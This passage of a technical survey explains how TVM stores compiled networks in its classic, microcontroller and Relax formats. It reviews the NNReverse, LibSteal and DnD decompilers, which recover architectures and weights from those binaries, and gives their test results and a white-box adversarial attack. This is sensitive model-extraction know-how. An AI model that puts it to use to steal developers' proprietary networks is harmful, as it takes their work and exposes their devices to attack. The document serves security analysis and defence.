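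The C source is also easier to study than machine code, because an analyst can read the loop limits directly without working out which instructions belong to which loop. The memory summary in metadata.json lists the operator functions by name and the working memory each one needs. It also gives the total size of the constants, which would be 37,632 bytes for the example if the summary counts the example's one weight array.

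A developer would normally build firmware from the archive and ship only the firmware. The device doesn't need relay.txt or metadata.json to run the network, so neither has to be in the firmware. Compiling the C source discards its comments and variable names. But a contractor who integrates the model into a product may receive the whole archive, or someone may find it on a badly protected build server, and they could then read the model without a decompiler.

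The executor determines what remains in the firmware. Firmware that uses the graph executor must contain the JSON and the function names. TVM also had an ahead-of-time executor, which Apache TVM's *Module-based Model Runtime Interface for AOT* describes as a generated function that runs the whole Relay model. At the time of that proposal, the model needed known shapes and a graph without branches, and it had to run entirely on a CPU. Firmware built this way doesn't need the JSON, so the topology is only in the machine code. The developer can also strip the function names, because the code can call each function by address.

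### Why TVM dropped Relay

The single library and the archive both depend on Relay, which TVM no longer uses. In *Phasing out Legacy Components*, a thread on TVM's forum, the maintainers proposed moving to Relax, a newer graph language. They argued that volunteers couldn't keep one compiler pipeline working for every model and every device. Some of the older parts had already lost their maintainers. Many of the old tests were also slow because they had to run a whole model, while tests in the new design could often just compare the structure of two programs.

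Companies that depended on the older parts objected. A developer at the chipmaker Infineon wrote that mature support for Arm's embedded processors was a key reason for choosing TVM, and that TVM would be close to a "non starter" for its products without that support. Another participant reported that Arm China had built its own compiler passes on Relay, and doubted that Relax could import as many models as Relay. A contributor later announced that Relax could import every ONNX operator that Relay supported (ONNX is a common format for exchanging networks), but this didn't replace the embedded support.

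The maintainers then said that microTVM, the part of the project for microcontrollers, would remain in version 0.18 and earlier releases but that nobody was actively maintaining it. A long-time user replied in *Phasing out Legacy Components* that its ahead-of-time executor and memory planner had made TVM attractive for research on custom accelerators. Another developer had always avoided microTVM, preferring to take TVM's generated C code and write the rest by hand.

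According to the release notes, Apache TVM 0.19 phased out microTVM, and version 0.20 phased out Relay's Python and C++ components, cleaned up the data structures Relay had used at run time and introduced a new entry point, tvm.compile.

The graph executor's removal is harder to trace, because the notes for 0.20 don't mention it and even list an addition to the graph runtime's interface. But the code that wrote the graph JSON took Relay programs as input, so without Relay there was no longer a standard way to produce a new JSON. The executor has since gone too. In version 0.14, TVM's runtime directory had folders for the graph executor, the ahead-of-time executor, the C runtime and microTVM. The current directory has none of these, but it still has the folder for the virtual machine that runs Relax programs.

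Relay-era files are still worth understanding because removing code from TVM doesn't change products already shipped. The decompilers that Liu et al. and Wu et al. published in 2022 also predate the removal.

### What a Relax executable contains

A Relax executable is a shared library with four main parts, according to Apache TVM's *Relax Virtual Machine*:

- a function table, which lists every function with its name, its number of arguments and its parameter names
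- a constant pool, which holds weights and other fixed values such as shapes
- bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a program in the runtime, the virtual machine, carries out
- compiled kernels, which are the operator functions in machine code

(These kernels have nothing to do with the grid of weights in a convolution.)

The bytecode replaces the graph JSON and has only four kinds of instruction. Call runs a function and stores the result in a numbered slot, or register. Ret returns a result, Goto jumps to another instruction, and If jumps when a condition is false. The kernels and external libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, not the virtual machine, do the arithmetic on the network's data.

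Unlike the graph JSON, the bytecode has an official description. *Add Relax VM architecture documentation* (Hong, 2026) replaced a three-paragraph summary with a full page on the instructions, their encoding and the file format.

### Exporting a small network

Apache TVM's tutorial *Export and Load Relax Executables* takes a small PyTorch network through the whole process. The network flattens a 28×28 greyscale image into 784 numbers. A fully connected layer turns these into 128 numbers, a ReLU follows, and a second fully connected layer produces ten scores. The two layers have 101,770 parameters, which take up 407,080 bytes at 32 bits each.

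The developer first exports the network from PyTorch with a sample input and translates it into Relax. The tutorial sets an option that keeps the weights as inputs to the program instead of building them in as constants. It then separates out the weights, compiles the program for an ordinary CPU and writes mlp_cpu.so. Intermediate object files such as lib0.o also appear in the output folder, but the device doesn't need them.

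The weights go into model_params.npz, an archive in the format of the Python library NumPy. The four arrays are named p_0 to p_3, in the order the program expects them. NumPy can open the file and show the type and shape of every array, so an analyst can read it without knowing TVM.

Developers can embed the weights in the library by changing one setting when they import the model. They then ship only the library, but have to recompile it to change a weight. The tutorial recommends separate files for most production use.

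When weights are inputs, their values aren't available at compile time, so the compiler can't merge a batch normalisation into a convolution or reorder the weights in advance. A network exported as in the tutorial should therefore keep its batch-normalisation constants as separate arrays, in the developer's layout. Someone who obtained both files could rebuild a network closer to the original than the classic files usually allow.

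### Loading it and printing its statistics

On the device, the application loads mlp_cpu.so, creates a virtual machine for the chosen processor and reads the arrays from the .npz file. It then calls the function "main" with the image followed by the four weight arrays. As with the classic files, the device also needs the TVM runtime, and its processor has to support the instructions that the developer compiled for. (The complete script printed in the tutorial needs a small correction, because it stores the output under one variable name and then looks for it under two others.)

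The tutorial also calls a function named "stats" on the loaded library. The Apache TVM source code shows what this prints: the shape of every array in the constant pool, any other constants, and the name of every function. If the developer had embedded the weights, the output could look like this invented example:

```
Relax VM executable statistics:
  Constant pool (# 4): [[128, 784], [128], [10, 128], [10]]
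  Globals (#4): [reshape, matmul_add_relu, matmul_add, main]
```

These lines are almost enough to reconstruct the architecture. The arrays show two fully connected layers, from 784 numbers to 128 and from 128 to 10, each with biases. The function names show where the ReLU goes. If the weights were in a separate file, the list would not include the four shapes, but the kernels would still check them.

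A function named "as_text" prints the instructions. For the tutorial's network, with the weights as inputs, a simplified listing might be:

```
@main:
  call  reshape          in: %0          dst: %5
  call  matmul_add_relu  in: %5, %1, %2  dst: %6
  call  matmul_add       in: %6, %3, %4  dst: %7
  ret   %7
```

Register 0 holds the image, and registers 1 to 4 hold the weights and biases. The register numbers reveal the topology, since the first layer writes its result to register 6 and the second layer reads it from there. In a ResNet, a shortcut would appear as a register that two later calls read. A real listing is longer because it also has calls that check the input and allocate memory. With embedded weights, c[0] to c[3] would replace registers 1 to 4 and point to entries in the constant pool.

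The instructions take little space. A Call is stored as four 64-bit numbers (the instruction code, the destination, the function's position in the table and the number of arguments) plus one more for each argument. The three calls above take 5, 7 and 7 numbers and Ret takes 2, for a total of 21 numbers, or 168 bytes, compared with 407,080 bytes of weights.

The stride and padding of a compiled convolution are in the machine code, as in the classic library, not in the bytecode. But an instruction can carry a literal number as an argument, so a setting that the compiler passes directly to an external function could be readable in the bytecode.

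Bytecode can describe networks that the graph JSON can't. The If and Goto instructions allow branches, and a built-in function called match_shape can store a dimension that isn't known until the program runs, such as the number of images in a batch. The kernel can't compare such a dimension with a fixed number, so an analyst couldn't read its size from the kernel's checks.

### How the executable is stored

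TVM packs the bytecode and its supporting data into the shared library as a single block. The block starts with an eight-byte marker, D225DE2F4214151E, and a version number, currently 0.14, which is separate from TVM's own version. Four sections follow: the function table, memory scopes (which record the kind of memory a constant needs), the constant pool and the bytecode. The loader also accepts an older marker, ending in 1D, for files without the memory-scope section. It rejects any file whose version number differs from its own, so an analyst using "stats" or "as_text" needs a matching runtime.

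Each constant begins with a 4-byte type code. For a weight array, TVM then calls SaveDLTensor, which has the same name as the routine that writes each array in the classic parameter blob. An embedded weight is therefore about as easy to read as one in deploy.params.

The function table may also keep names that the classic format usually discards. It stores parameter names for each function, and PyTorch's export names each weight after its layer. If compilation preserves those names, they could show how the developer organised the network, even though the .npz file contains only the names p_0 to p_3.

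A developer can hide the order of the calls by choosing a different execution mode. In "compiled" mode, TVM turns the bytecode into machine code as well, in a function named \_\_vmtir\_\_main. This avoids interpreting instructions at run time but produces more code. The "as_text" listing then has one line for "main", with its number of inputs, and no instructions. An analyst has to recover the topology from the machine code, as with the ahead-of-time executor on a microcontroller.

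Compiled mode doesn't protect the embedded weights, because they remain in the constant pool. In the default mode, the order of the calls is easy to observe even without the listing. The virtual machine's official debugging hook, set_instrument, runs a developer's own function before and after every Call and gives it the called function's name and arguments. One run with this hook would record the operators in order, with the tensors that passed between them.

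### Where the information moves

The packages differ mainly in where they keep the topology and the operator attributes:

| Package | Topology | Operator types | Operator attributes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single library | JSON in the packed data | function names | machine code, with some inferable from shapes | packed data, or a separate file |
| Microcontroller archive | graph.json and relay.txt | relay.txt, function names | plain text in relay.txt | parameter blob |
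| Firmware with graph executor | JSON | function names | machine code | constant data |
| Firmware with ahead-of-time executor | order of calls in machine code | arithmetic, and names if the developer keeps them | machine code | constant data |
| Relax executable, bytecode mode | registers in the instructions | function table | machine code | constant pool or .npz file |
| Relax executable, compiled mode | machine code | arithmetic, and any remaining names | machine code | constant pool or .npz file |

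### Which older tools still work

A script that parses the graph JSON works on the archive's `graph.json` and on the text that `get_graph_json` returns. It doesn't work on a Relax executable, which has no JSON. The closest replacement is a script that reads the output of `as_text`.

Scripts that read the parameter blob fail on both Relax arrangements. NumPy can read the .npz file instead. Embedded weights lack the file marker and list of names found at the start of the blob, but the code that reads each array can probably be reused with small changes.

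Python scripts that call TVM also need changes, because version 0.20 and later no longer have the Relay functions, and version 0.22 renamed NDArray, TVM's basic array type, to Tensor. Loading an old library through TVM therefore requires an old release that still includes the graph executor.

Version 0.22 also added a prefix to the names of exported functions and changed parts of the binary interface between the runtime and compiled code. A tool that looks for exact function names or expects the classic six-parameter call would need an update. Decompilers that identify operators from their arithmetic depend less on the packaging, because a convolution multiplies the same weights and inputs however it is packaged.

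## NNReverse and LibSteal: recovery from TVM's own output files

NNReverse (2022) and LibSteal (2023) recover networks from TVM's classic output by recognising each operator's machine code. NNReverse needs all three files, while LibSteal needs only the operator library.

NNReverse and LibSteal both work because a compiler generates much the same code each time it compiles the same operator. In *FlatD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the softmax functions of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, after compiling both with TVM's optimisations turned off. The two functions had almost identical instruction sequences and branching.

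The same operator rarely compiles to identical code. A convolution with 64 channels has different loop limits from one with 128, and Intel and Arm processors use different instructions. Both tools therefore use a trained model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar vectors. They then look for the nearest vector with a known label.

### How NNReverse represents a function

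Chen and colleagues, who built NNReverse, assume that the attacker has the graph JSON, the parameter blob and a stripped operator library. The JSON supplies the topology and the blob supplies the weights, so the attacker mainly has to identify the operator type of each function.

NNReverse first compiles networks with known architectures and keeps the debugging information, which provides a label for every function. It then trains a model on these functions and stores a vector for each one. To identify an unknown function, it disassembles the function, computes its vector and copies the label of the nearest stored vector.

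Part of the vector describes the function's instructions. An instruction has an opcode, which names the operation, and operands, which are the registers, addresses or numbers it works on. NNReverse represents the instruction `sub ecx, 1` as:

vector(sub), followed by ½ · (vector(ecx) + vector(1))

Any number of 1,000 or more becomes the word "large", which keeps the vocabulary small enough to learn. When Chen and colleagues treated each whole instruction as one word, an average of 70% of the instructions in image networks were missing from the vocabulary. Splitting the instructions into several words reduced that average to 14%, and for language networks the share fell from 80% to 32%.

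The simplification loses some detail. Averaging ignores the order of the operands, so copying register A to register B looks the same as copying B to A. Two convolutions also look the same at that point in the code if their kernel rows are 1,840 and 1,888 bytes apart, although this distance can help to reveal the padding or dilation. The vectors are better for telling a convolution from a pooling than for telling apart convolutions with different settings.

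The model then learns a vector for the whole function, much as the earlier method doc2vec does for documents. It adjusts the vector until the vector and the neighbouring instructions together predict each instruction well.

The rest of the vector describes control flow. NNReverse divides the function into blocks, which are runs of instructions with no jump in the middle, and builds a graph showing which block can follow which. A loop appears as a path back to an earlier block. The model learns similar vectors for functions that contain similar patterns of neighboring blocks.

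NNReverse scales the two parts to the same length and joins them. It compares functions by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. With the parts scaled this way, the comparison is a simple average:

similarity = ½ · (instruction similarity + control-flow similarity)

Control flow therefore gets half the weight, although it performs much worse than instructions do. Chen and colleagues measured each part by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the tool's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the tool finds). On image networks, control flow alone scored 0.528 and instructions alone scored 0.846. Adding control flow to instructions raised the score only to 0.847 on image networks, and from 0.696 to 0.703 on language networks.

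### Tests on more than 100,000 functions

Chen and colleagues compiled trained networks from the public collections TorchVision and Hugging Face with TVM, for four platforms at several optimisation levels. This produced 100,105 functions from the image networks and 11,008 from the language networks. They used 80% of the functions for training and 20% for testing.

The best of the older methods on the combined data was Asm2Vec, which also learns vectors for machine code:

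| Platform | Image networks: NNReverse | Image networks: Asm2Vec | Language networks: NNReverse | Language networks: Asm2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| AArch64 (64-bit Arm) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Android | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Intel | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| All four | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The lead over Asm2Vec is large on every platform. Language networks may score lower partly because they supplied only about a tenth as many training functions. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Intel scored higher with 808 language-network functions than Android did with 2,647.

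The scores may overstate how well the method works, because Chen and colleagues seem to have split the data by function rather than by network. VGG-11 and VGG-19, for example, begin with the same convolution and end with the same fully connected layers. If one network's version of a shared layer was in the training set and the other's was in the test set, NNReverse only had to recognise a near copy. Li and colleagues found that more than half of the TVM training data for BTD, a later decompiler, also appeared in its test set.

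The F1 measure comes from research on naming program functions, where a predicted name earns partial credit for each correct word, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the labels were exactly right. If Chen and colleagues applied it the same way, calling a fused convolution and ReLU a plain convolution would still earn some credit.

Small error rates add up over a whole network. If NNReverse had an independent 85% chance of labelling each function correctly, it would label every function in a 20-function network correctly only about 4% of the time.

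### The seven rebuilt networks

To rebuild a network, NNReverse reads the JSON and collects the nodes that call compiled functions. It then repeats four steps until it reaches the network's output:

1. Choose a node whose inputs are all available.
2. Find that node's function in the library.
3. Label the function by its nearest match.
4. Compute the node's output, so that later nodes can use it.

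A convolution's output depends on its stride, padding and dilation, but the published procedure has no separate step for finding them. The shapes in the JSON narrow down the possible values, and for a well-known network the usual ones would often be right.

Chen and colleagues report rebuilding seven networks with an accuracy loss of 0.00. The smallest, LeNet-5, has 7 layers and 0.44 million parameters. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 have 175 layers each, and VGG-19 has 143.67 million parameters. The others are ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG-11.

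These results show that complete recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. Chen and colleagues chose seven networks whose functions had high similarity scores, explaining that a learned method can't guarantee correct results. They don't report how many other networks they tried. All seven are image networks, although language networks were the harder case.

The test was also weak. Chen and colleagues fed random inputs to the original and rebuilt networks and compared their accuracy. Random noise has no correct label, so accuracy presumably means how often the two networks chose the same class. A classifier may put almost all noise in one class, so two networks could agree on every random input but disagree on photographs. Comparing the full list of output scores, or using real images, would have been more convincing.

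A loss of zero is still plausible. The topology and weights come straight from the files, so a network rebuilt with the right operators and settings should compute the same function as the original.

### When the classifier is needed

With a standard TVM build, an analyst who has all three files can read the operator types from the function names in the JSON without a classifier. NNReverse itself has to use these names to match each node to a function in the library.

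Apache TVM's *compile engine* builds the names. Each name starts with "fused", and the engine appends each operator's name after it has processed that operator's inputs. "fused_nn_conv2d_expand_dims_add_nn_relu" therefore lists the operators in the order they run. Stripping the library doesn't remove these names.

A short script could label the functions without any training data or machine code, and it wouldn't make the mistakes that a classifier makes.

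Very long names are a partial exception. TVM cuts a name after 80 characters and adds a hash, a number computed from the full name. Apache TVM 0.11 still did this. The name for a convolution with a bias and a ReLU has only 39 characters, so the limit mainly affects long chains of simple operators. The first 80 characters remain readable, and an analyst could test guesses at the full name by hashing them.

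The classifier becomes useful if a developer hides the names. TVM had no obvious setting for this. When a forum user asked in *How to customize node names?* how to add a prefix and a suffix, the reply pointed to the compiler's source code. A developer could modify the compiler to replace every name with a meaningless one, as long as the JSON and the library still matched. An analyst could then read the graph and the weights but not the operator types, which is the situation NNReverse assumes.

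Stand-alone programs, such as firmware built with TVM's ahead-of-time executor, can lack both the function names and the graph JSON. NNReverse's classifier could still label the functions, but the analyst would need another way to find the connections between them. Possible methods include those in DnD and in BTD, which Liu and colleagues built to recover complete networks from executables.

### LibSteal: starting from the library alone

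*LibSteal* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2023) assumes that the attacker has only the operator library and that nobody has obfuscated its machine code. The paper argued that the graph JSON was specific to TVM and that TVM's developers planned to drop it, which they later did.

LibSteal gets the tensor shapes from the checks at the start of each function. It looks for calls to `TVMAPISetLastError`, which records an error message when a check fails, and traces back to the comparisons that trigger them. In one function from VGG16, the comparisons contain the hexadecimal numbers 1, 40, 20 and 20, so the tensor is 1×64×32×32. LibSteal groups the numbers by memory address to separate one tensor from the next.

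LibSteal then isolates the loops, where most of the arithmetic happens. Blocks belong to the same loop nest if each can reach all the others by following jumps. LibSteal keeps these blocks and discards the rest, including the shape checks and the code that saves registers.

NNReverse searches a fixed database, but LibSteal makes its own candidates. Given a function's input and output shapes, it works out which layer types and settings could connect them, and compiles an example of each. A model that follows the design of Asm2Vec then compares the loops. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a VGG16 function that turns 64 maps of 32×32 into 64 maps of 16×16:

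| Candidate | Similarity to the unknown function |
|---|---|
| Max pooling, 2×2 window | 0.9356 |
| Average pooling, 2×2 window | 0.522 |
| Convolution, 2×2 kernel, stride 2 | 0.272 |

Max pooling is the correct answer. Average pooling moves through the image in the same way but does different arithmetic at each position, which may be why it came second.

Using candidates of the same shape removes much of the variation that NNReverse has to learn to ignore, and means that a match can reveal the layer's settings as well as its type. The example is a weak test of this, because a 3×3 max pooling with stride 2 and padding 1 also turns 32×32 maps into 16×16 maps but isn't among the three candidates. Zhang and colleagues report how many layers and layer types LibSteal recovered, but not how often it found the right stride, padding or window.

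The settings are the more useful result, because the function names in a standard TVM library already give the operator types.

### Connecting the layers

LibSteal next adds a possible connection wherever one layer's output shape matches another's input shape. It then searches for a path from the network's input to its output that uses every convolution and pooling exactly once. ReLU and batch normalisation can appear any number of times, and LibSteal attaches them directly to the layers they fit. When a layer needs several inputs, as in a ResNet shortcut, it traces back through the graph to find the others.

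The rule that each convolution appears once shortens the search, but it is often wrong because identical layers can share a function. If three identical convolutions share one, LibSteal would rebuild them as a single convolution.

Zhang and colleagues tested LibSteal on a small classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on three larger networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour images. The library contains no weights, so they trained each recovered architecture from scratch, with the same data and training settings as the original:

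| Network | Layers recovered | Original accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 10 of 11 | 99.17% | 99.04% |
| VGG16 | 38 of 60 | 93.16% | 90.59% |
| ResNet20 | 49 of 72 | 91.65% | 83.92% |
| MobileNet | 66 of 91 | 83.16% | 75.00% |

The layer missing from the MNIST classifier is dropout, which does nothing after training, so LibSteal recovered everything in the compiled program. Dropout also accounts for some of VGG16's missing layers. Most of the other omissions come from repeated layers.

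VGG16 lost the largest share of its layers but only 2.57 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 7.73 for ResNet20 and 8.16 for MobileNet. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some layers matter more than others and that the main structure of VGG16 survived.

These accuracy figures show whether the recovered design is good, but not whether the copy behaves like the original, because two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. An attacker would also need suitable training data, which is often the most valuable thing the developer has. The recovered architecture could still save a competitor some design work, or help someone who plans to train a substitute on the original network's outputs.

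Zhang and colleagues rejected the option of letting every function repeat, training each possible architecture and keeping the most accurate, because it would be far too slow. With ten functions that could each appear one to five times, there would be 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations to train.

The parameter blob would solve most of this problem. Identical convolutions share code but normally have their own weights, so three weight arrays of the same shape indicate three layers. Zhang and colleagues say they could recover the exact network if they had the JSON or even just the parameter file.

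### Optimised and stand-alone programs

In their comparison of decompilers, Li and colleagues say that LibSteal can't handle stand-alone executables or compiler optimisations and that its recovered models have relatively low accuracy. They also mark it as lacking support for several processor architectures and for quantised models.

LibSteal depends on the shape checks in TVM's libraries, so stand-alone executables are a problem for it. According to Li and colleagues, the disassembled code of programs compiled with Glow, for example, lacks this shape information. Without the shapes, LibSteal cannot generate its candidates or connect the layers.

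Fusion makes the list of candidates much longer. Li and colleagues describe TVM's fused convolutions as a convolution, then any number of multiplications and additions, then sometimes an activation such as ReLU or clip (which limits values to a fixed range). With up to two arithmetic steps and either ReLU, clip or no activation, LibSteal would have to compile 21 versions of every convolution. The networks in its tests have batch normalisation and ReLU as separate layers, which suggests that TVM hadn't fused them.

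Layout changes also complicate recovery because LibSteal's size formula expects four dimensions. An analyst would have to restore the ordinary shape of any blocked tensor before listing the possible settings.

Li and colleagues found no official code for LibSteal, so they didn't run it and based their rating on its published design and results. They name LibSteal as one of the sources of NeuroDeX's method for reading tensor shapes.

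## DnD: recovering a network from microcontroller firmware

DnD, a decompiler that Wu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2022, takes stripped microcontroller firmware that was compiled ahead of time and produces a network in the ONNX format. Such firmware may contain neither the TVM graph JSON that NNReverse needs nor the shape checks in TVM's operator library that LibSteal needs.

DnD identifies operators by their arithmetic, because the same operator can look very different in machine code. Wu and colleagues compiled one convolution with TVM and Glow, then decompiled the results with Hex-Rays, which turns machine code into C-like text. TVM's version for Thumb, the compact instruction set of Arm microcontrollers, multiplied one input by one weight at a time. Glow's version for x86 processors added up eight products in a single statement, and each product covered four pairs of numbers.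 Another Glow version, with a different kernel size and padding, had different loops again. A search for fixed patterns would need a new pattern for almost every case.

### Locating the operators

Operators process large arrays, so their code usually consists of nested loops. DnD first lists every function that has at least two nested loops or calls a standard mathematical function such as the exponential, which softmax uses. It then finds the function that calls the most candidates on the list. This should be the inference function, which runs the whole network, so DnD discards any candidate that this function doesn't call. An audio filter, for example, might have nested loops, but the inference function wouldn't normally call it.

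### Finding the loop variables

Wu and colleagues explain the next steps with a very small convolution. It slides a 2×2 filter over a 3×3 input, with stride 1 and no padding, and produces a 2×2 output:

```
for i in 0, 1:
  for j in 0, 1:
    for u in 0, 1:
      for v in 0, 1:
        out[i][j] += in[i+u][j+v] * w[u][v]
```

The variables i and j choose an output position, and u and v choose a weight. In a stripped binary these variables are just registers, the processor's small internal storage slots, and many other registers are in use at the same time. DnD picks out the loop variables with three tests:

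- The code sets the register to a constant just before the loop starts.
- The register's value determines when the loop ends.
- Each pass through the loop changes the register by a constant amount.

The loop variable i starts at 0 and increases by 1 while it is less than 2, so a solver finds that the loop runs twice. DnD later uses these iteration counts to recover the sizes of the filter and the output.

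### Running the code on symbols

DnD then uses symbolic execution, which means running code with names in place of some of the numbers, so that the output is a formula. For example, if a register holds i, an instruction that adds 1 changes it to i + 1.

Branches make this method computationally intensive. An ordinary run takes one path at the test i < 2, but in a symbolic run i could be any number, so the analysis has to follow both paths. Each loop iteration adds another split. The first convolution in the three-layer classifier performs 442,368 multiplications, so following every path would be infeasible.

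DnD avoids this by going through each loop body once and then leaving the loop. One pass is enough because every pass does the same calculation on different numbers, and no pass depends on another's result. Compiled networks also have few other branches. Zhong, Wu and colleagues note in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* that even ReLU and max pooling, which choose the larger of two values, usually compile to instructions that don't branch.

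Memory needs special treatment as well. When the code reads an input or a weight, DnD doesn't fetch a number. It returns a label that records the address, such as "the value at in[i+u][j+v]". After one pass through the small convolution, DnD has this expression:

out[i][j] += in[i+u][j+v] · w[u][v]

The right side uses i, j, u and v, but the output address uses only i and j. The code must therefore add up the products over u and v, which gives the full formula:

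out[i][j] = Σ in[i+u][j+v] · w[u][v], summed over u and v

DnD stores the formula as a tree, with a sum at the top, a multiplication below it, and the input and the weight below that. It stores the loop counts with the tree.

Some branches don't decide when a loop ends. A convolution with padding, for example, may check whether the filter extends past the edge of the image. With one row of padding at the top, the test could be i + u < 1. DnD follows both paths from such a branch and keeps the condition, because it reveals the padding.

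### Why the formula survives a change of compiler

A compiler can rewrite the loops in many ways, but the new code must still compute the same output. Suppose it unrolls the innermost loop, which means writing out each pass separately, and fuses the convolution with a ReLU:

```
for i in 0, 1:
  for j in 0, 1:
    for u in 0, 1:
      out[i][j] += in[i+u][j]   * w[u][0]
      out[i][j] += in[i+u][j+1] * w[u][1]
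    out[i][j] = max(out[i][j], 0)
```

The variable v has disappeared and an extra operation appears at the end. DnD's symbolic run now gives two products and a ReLU. The two products differ only where one has 0 and the other has 1, so DnD puts a variable back in that position and recovers the original sum. It then splits off the ReLU as a separate operator, using the rule of thumb that the second operator in a fused pair is usually an activation.

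Memory layout also changes the code. Zhong and colleagues write out the same small convolution as TVM would produce it, with each array stored as a single row of numbers. The input index becomes 3i + 3u + j + v and the weight index becomes 2u + v. The first output is still in[0]·w[0] + in[1]·w[1] + in[3]·w[2] + in[4]·w[3].

Registers and instructions differ between processors, but the formula contains neither. An x86 instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers at once computes the same products as four separate Thumb multiplications. A compiler can still change the tree by swapping the two sides of an addition or replacing a multiplication by 2 with a bit shift. DnD therefore tries every order of the branches and simplifies expressions before comparing them.

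### Matching against templates

DnD identifies an operator by comparing its tree with a set of templates. Wu and colleagues made each template by writing a small example of an ONNX operator, compiling it with Glow and extracting its formula with the same procedure. This method needs no training data, unlike NNReverse's classifier, and adding an operator normally requires only one new example.

Most operators have distinctive trees. Max pooling, for example, takes a maximum where a convolution takes a sum, and it has no weights. But a convolution and a fully connected layer both add up products of inputs and weights, so their trees are the same. DnD separates them by counting loop variables. A fully connected layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs needs two, while a convolution needs at least four.

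### Rebuilding the network

The inference function calls the operators in order, which gives DnD the sequence but not the branches and shortcuts. To find these, DnD puts the smallest and largest loop values into each address formula and calculates which part of memory each operator reads and writes. If the small convolution's output is four 4-byte numbers starting at address 8,192, it fills addresses 8,192 to 8,207. A later operator that reads from those addresses is probably using that output. The order of the calls also matters, because different tensors can use the same memory at different times.

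The same comparison separates inputs from weights. Values that an earlier operator wrote are inputs, and the rest are weights.

DnD works out the attributes of a convolution in stages. The loops over the weights give the filter's size, the loops over the output give the output's size, and the edge checks give the padding. The stride then follows from this formula:

S = (In − F + 2P + 1) / Out

In and Out are the input and output widths, F is the filter's width, and P is the padding on each side. For the small convolution, the formula gives (3 − 2 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 1. The result isn't always a whole number. One layer of the ResNet in Wu and colleagues' tests reduces a width of 32 to 16 with a 3×3 filter and padding on only one side, so 2P becomes 1 and the formula gives 31/16, or about 1.94, which has to be rounded up to 2.

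The address formula also contains the stride and dilation. Wu and colleagues explain how DnD recovers the filter shape, padding and stride, but not how it would recover a dilation other than 1.

DnD then copies the weights from the binary. If the small filter starts at address 4,096, the weight w[u][v] is at 4,096 + 4·(2u + v), so the four weights are at 4,096, 4,100, 4,104 and 4,108. Finally, DnD writes the operators, connections, attributes and weights to an ONNX file. It skips any operator it can't identify, continues with the others and reports where the skipped function is.

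### Tests on 15 binaries

Wu and colleagues first checked how many operators DnD could handle. They collected 37 well-known networks, which together used 70 types of operator, and produced templates for 59 of them. Those 59 cover every operator in 30 of the 37 networks. (The paper's appendix marks 13 operators as unsupported, which would leave 57.)

Most of the failures involve sorting or searching, where one pass through a loop doesn't capture the calculation, or recurrent operators such as LSTM, which feed their own results back in as inputs. Glow couldn't compile a few others, including Erf, which the standard definition of GELU, the activation function in many language models, uses.

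A network counted as supported if DnD had a template for each of its operators. Wu and colleagues actually decompiled three:

| Network | Operators | Connections | Weights | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 12 | 12 | 6,000 | handwritten digits |
| ResNet v1 | 25 | 27 | 80,000 | CIFAR-10 |
| MobileNets v2 | 105 | 115 | 3.4 million | ImageNet photographs |

The researchers compiled all three networks with Glow for Thumb, AArch64 and x86-64, and with TVM for Thumb and x86-64 only, because TVM's ahead-of-time compiler for microcontrollers didn't support AArch64. From each of the 15 binaries, DnD recovered a network with the same operators and connections as the original. After recompilation, the recovered networks gave the same labels as the originals on all 10,000 test images.

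These results are much better than LibSteal's, and the test is more convincing than NNReverse's because it used real images instead of random inputs. Wu and colleagues compared only the labels, not the scores, but a wrong stride or a misplaced block of weights would almost certainly have changed some of the 10,000 labels.

The six TVM binaries are the best evidence that the formulas don't depend on the compiler, because the templates came from Glow. The structural match is a little less impressive, because the original ResNet graph in the paper has no batch normalisation for the compiler to fold away. The test therefore didn't include the kind of information that compilation destroys.

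### A network on a real microcontroller

Wu and colleagues also tested DnD on a commercial development board with an Arm Cortex-M7 processor. They used the chipmaker's own tools, which include Glow, to build an image classifier from the ResNet and install it. They then copied the program out of the board's memory and decompiled it. They ran the recovered network on a desktop computer and the original on the board, and the two networks' predictions matched for all 1,000 images.

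The recovered network made adversarial attacks much stronger. Wu and colleagues changed the 1,000 images by the same small maximum amount in two ways, once using the recovered weights and once with a black-box method:

| Images | Accuracy of the network on the board |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 88.4% |
| Black-box attack | 57.3% |
| White-box attack, using the recovered network | 11.4% |

The white-box attack reduced accuracy by 77 percentage points, about two and a half times as much as the black-box attack. Random guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%, so the attack left the classifier nearly useless. The comparison covers one network and one black-box method, and a better black-box attack might have narrowed the gap.

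The experiment shows that DnD can decompile firmware built with ordinary vendor tools. It does not show how easily someone could copy the firmware from a finished product, because the researchers built the application themselves and had full access to the board.

### What DnD assumes

DnD assumes that the developer hasn't obfuscated the binary and that the analyst has already unpacked any encrypted or compressed program. The researchers knew of no obfuscated network binaries at the time. DnD also depends on angr, an open-source binary analysis tool, to recover the possible paths through each function.

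DnD works only on networks that run on general-purpose processors. Accelerators such as graphics chips have many different instruction sets, which standard disassemblers often can't decode. NVIDIA supplies a disassembler for its own chips but keeps most details of the instructions secret. DnD also can't handle the output of some compilers for general-purpose processors, including Google's XLA, because the compiled programs call ready-made mathematical libraries that DnD would first have to recognise.

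Wu and colleagues exclude interpreter-based deployments because the accompanying configuration file already contains the model. This is a good reason when the file's format is public, as with TensorFlow Lite, but a weaker one when the vendor keeps the format secret. *NEUROSCOPE*, a 2025 paper with the same lead author, notes that many devices have files in secret formats and proposes a method that examines each operator's inputs and outputs instead of its code.

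### Cost, fusion and model size

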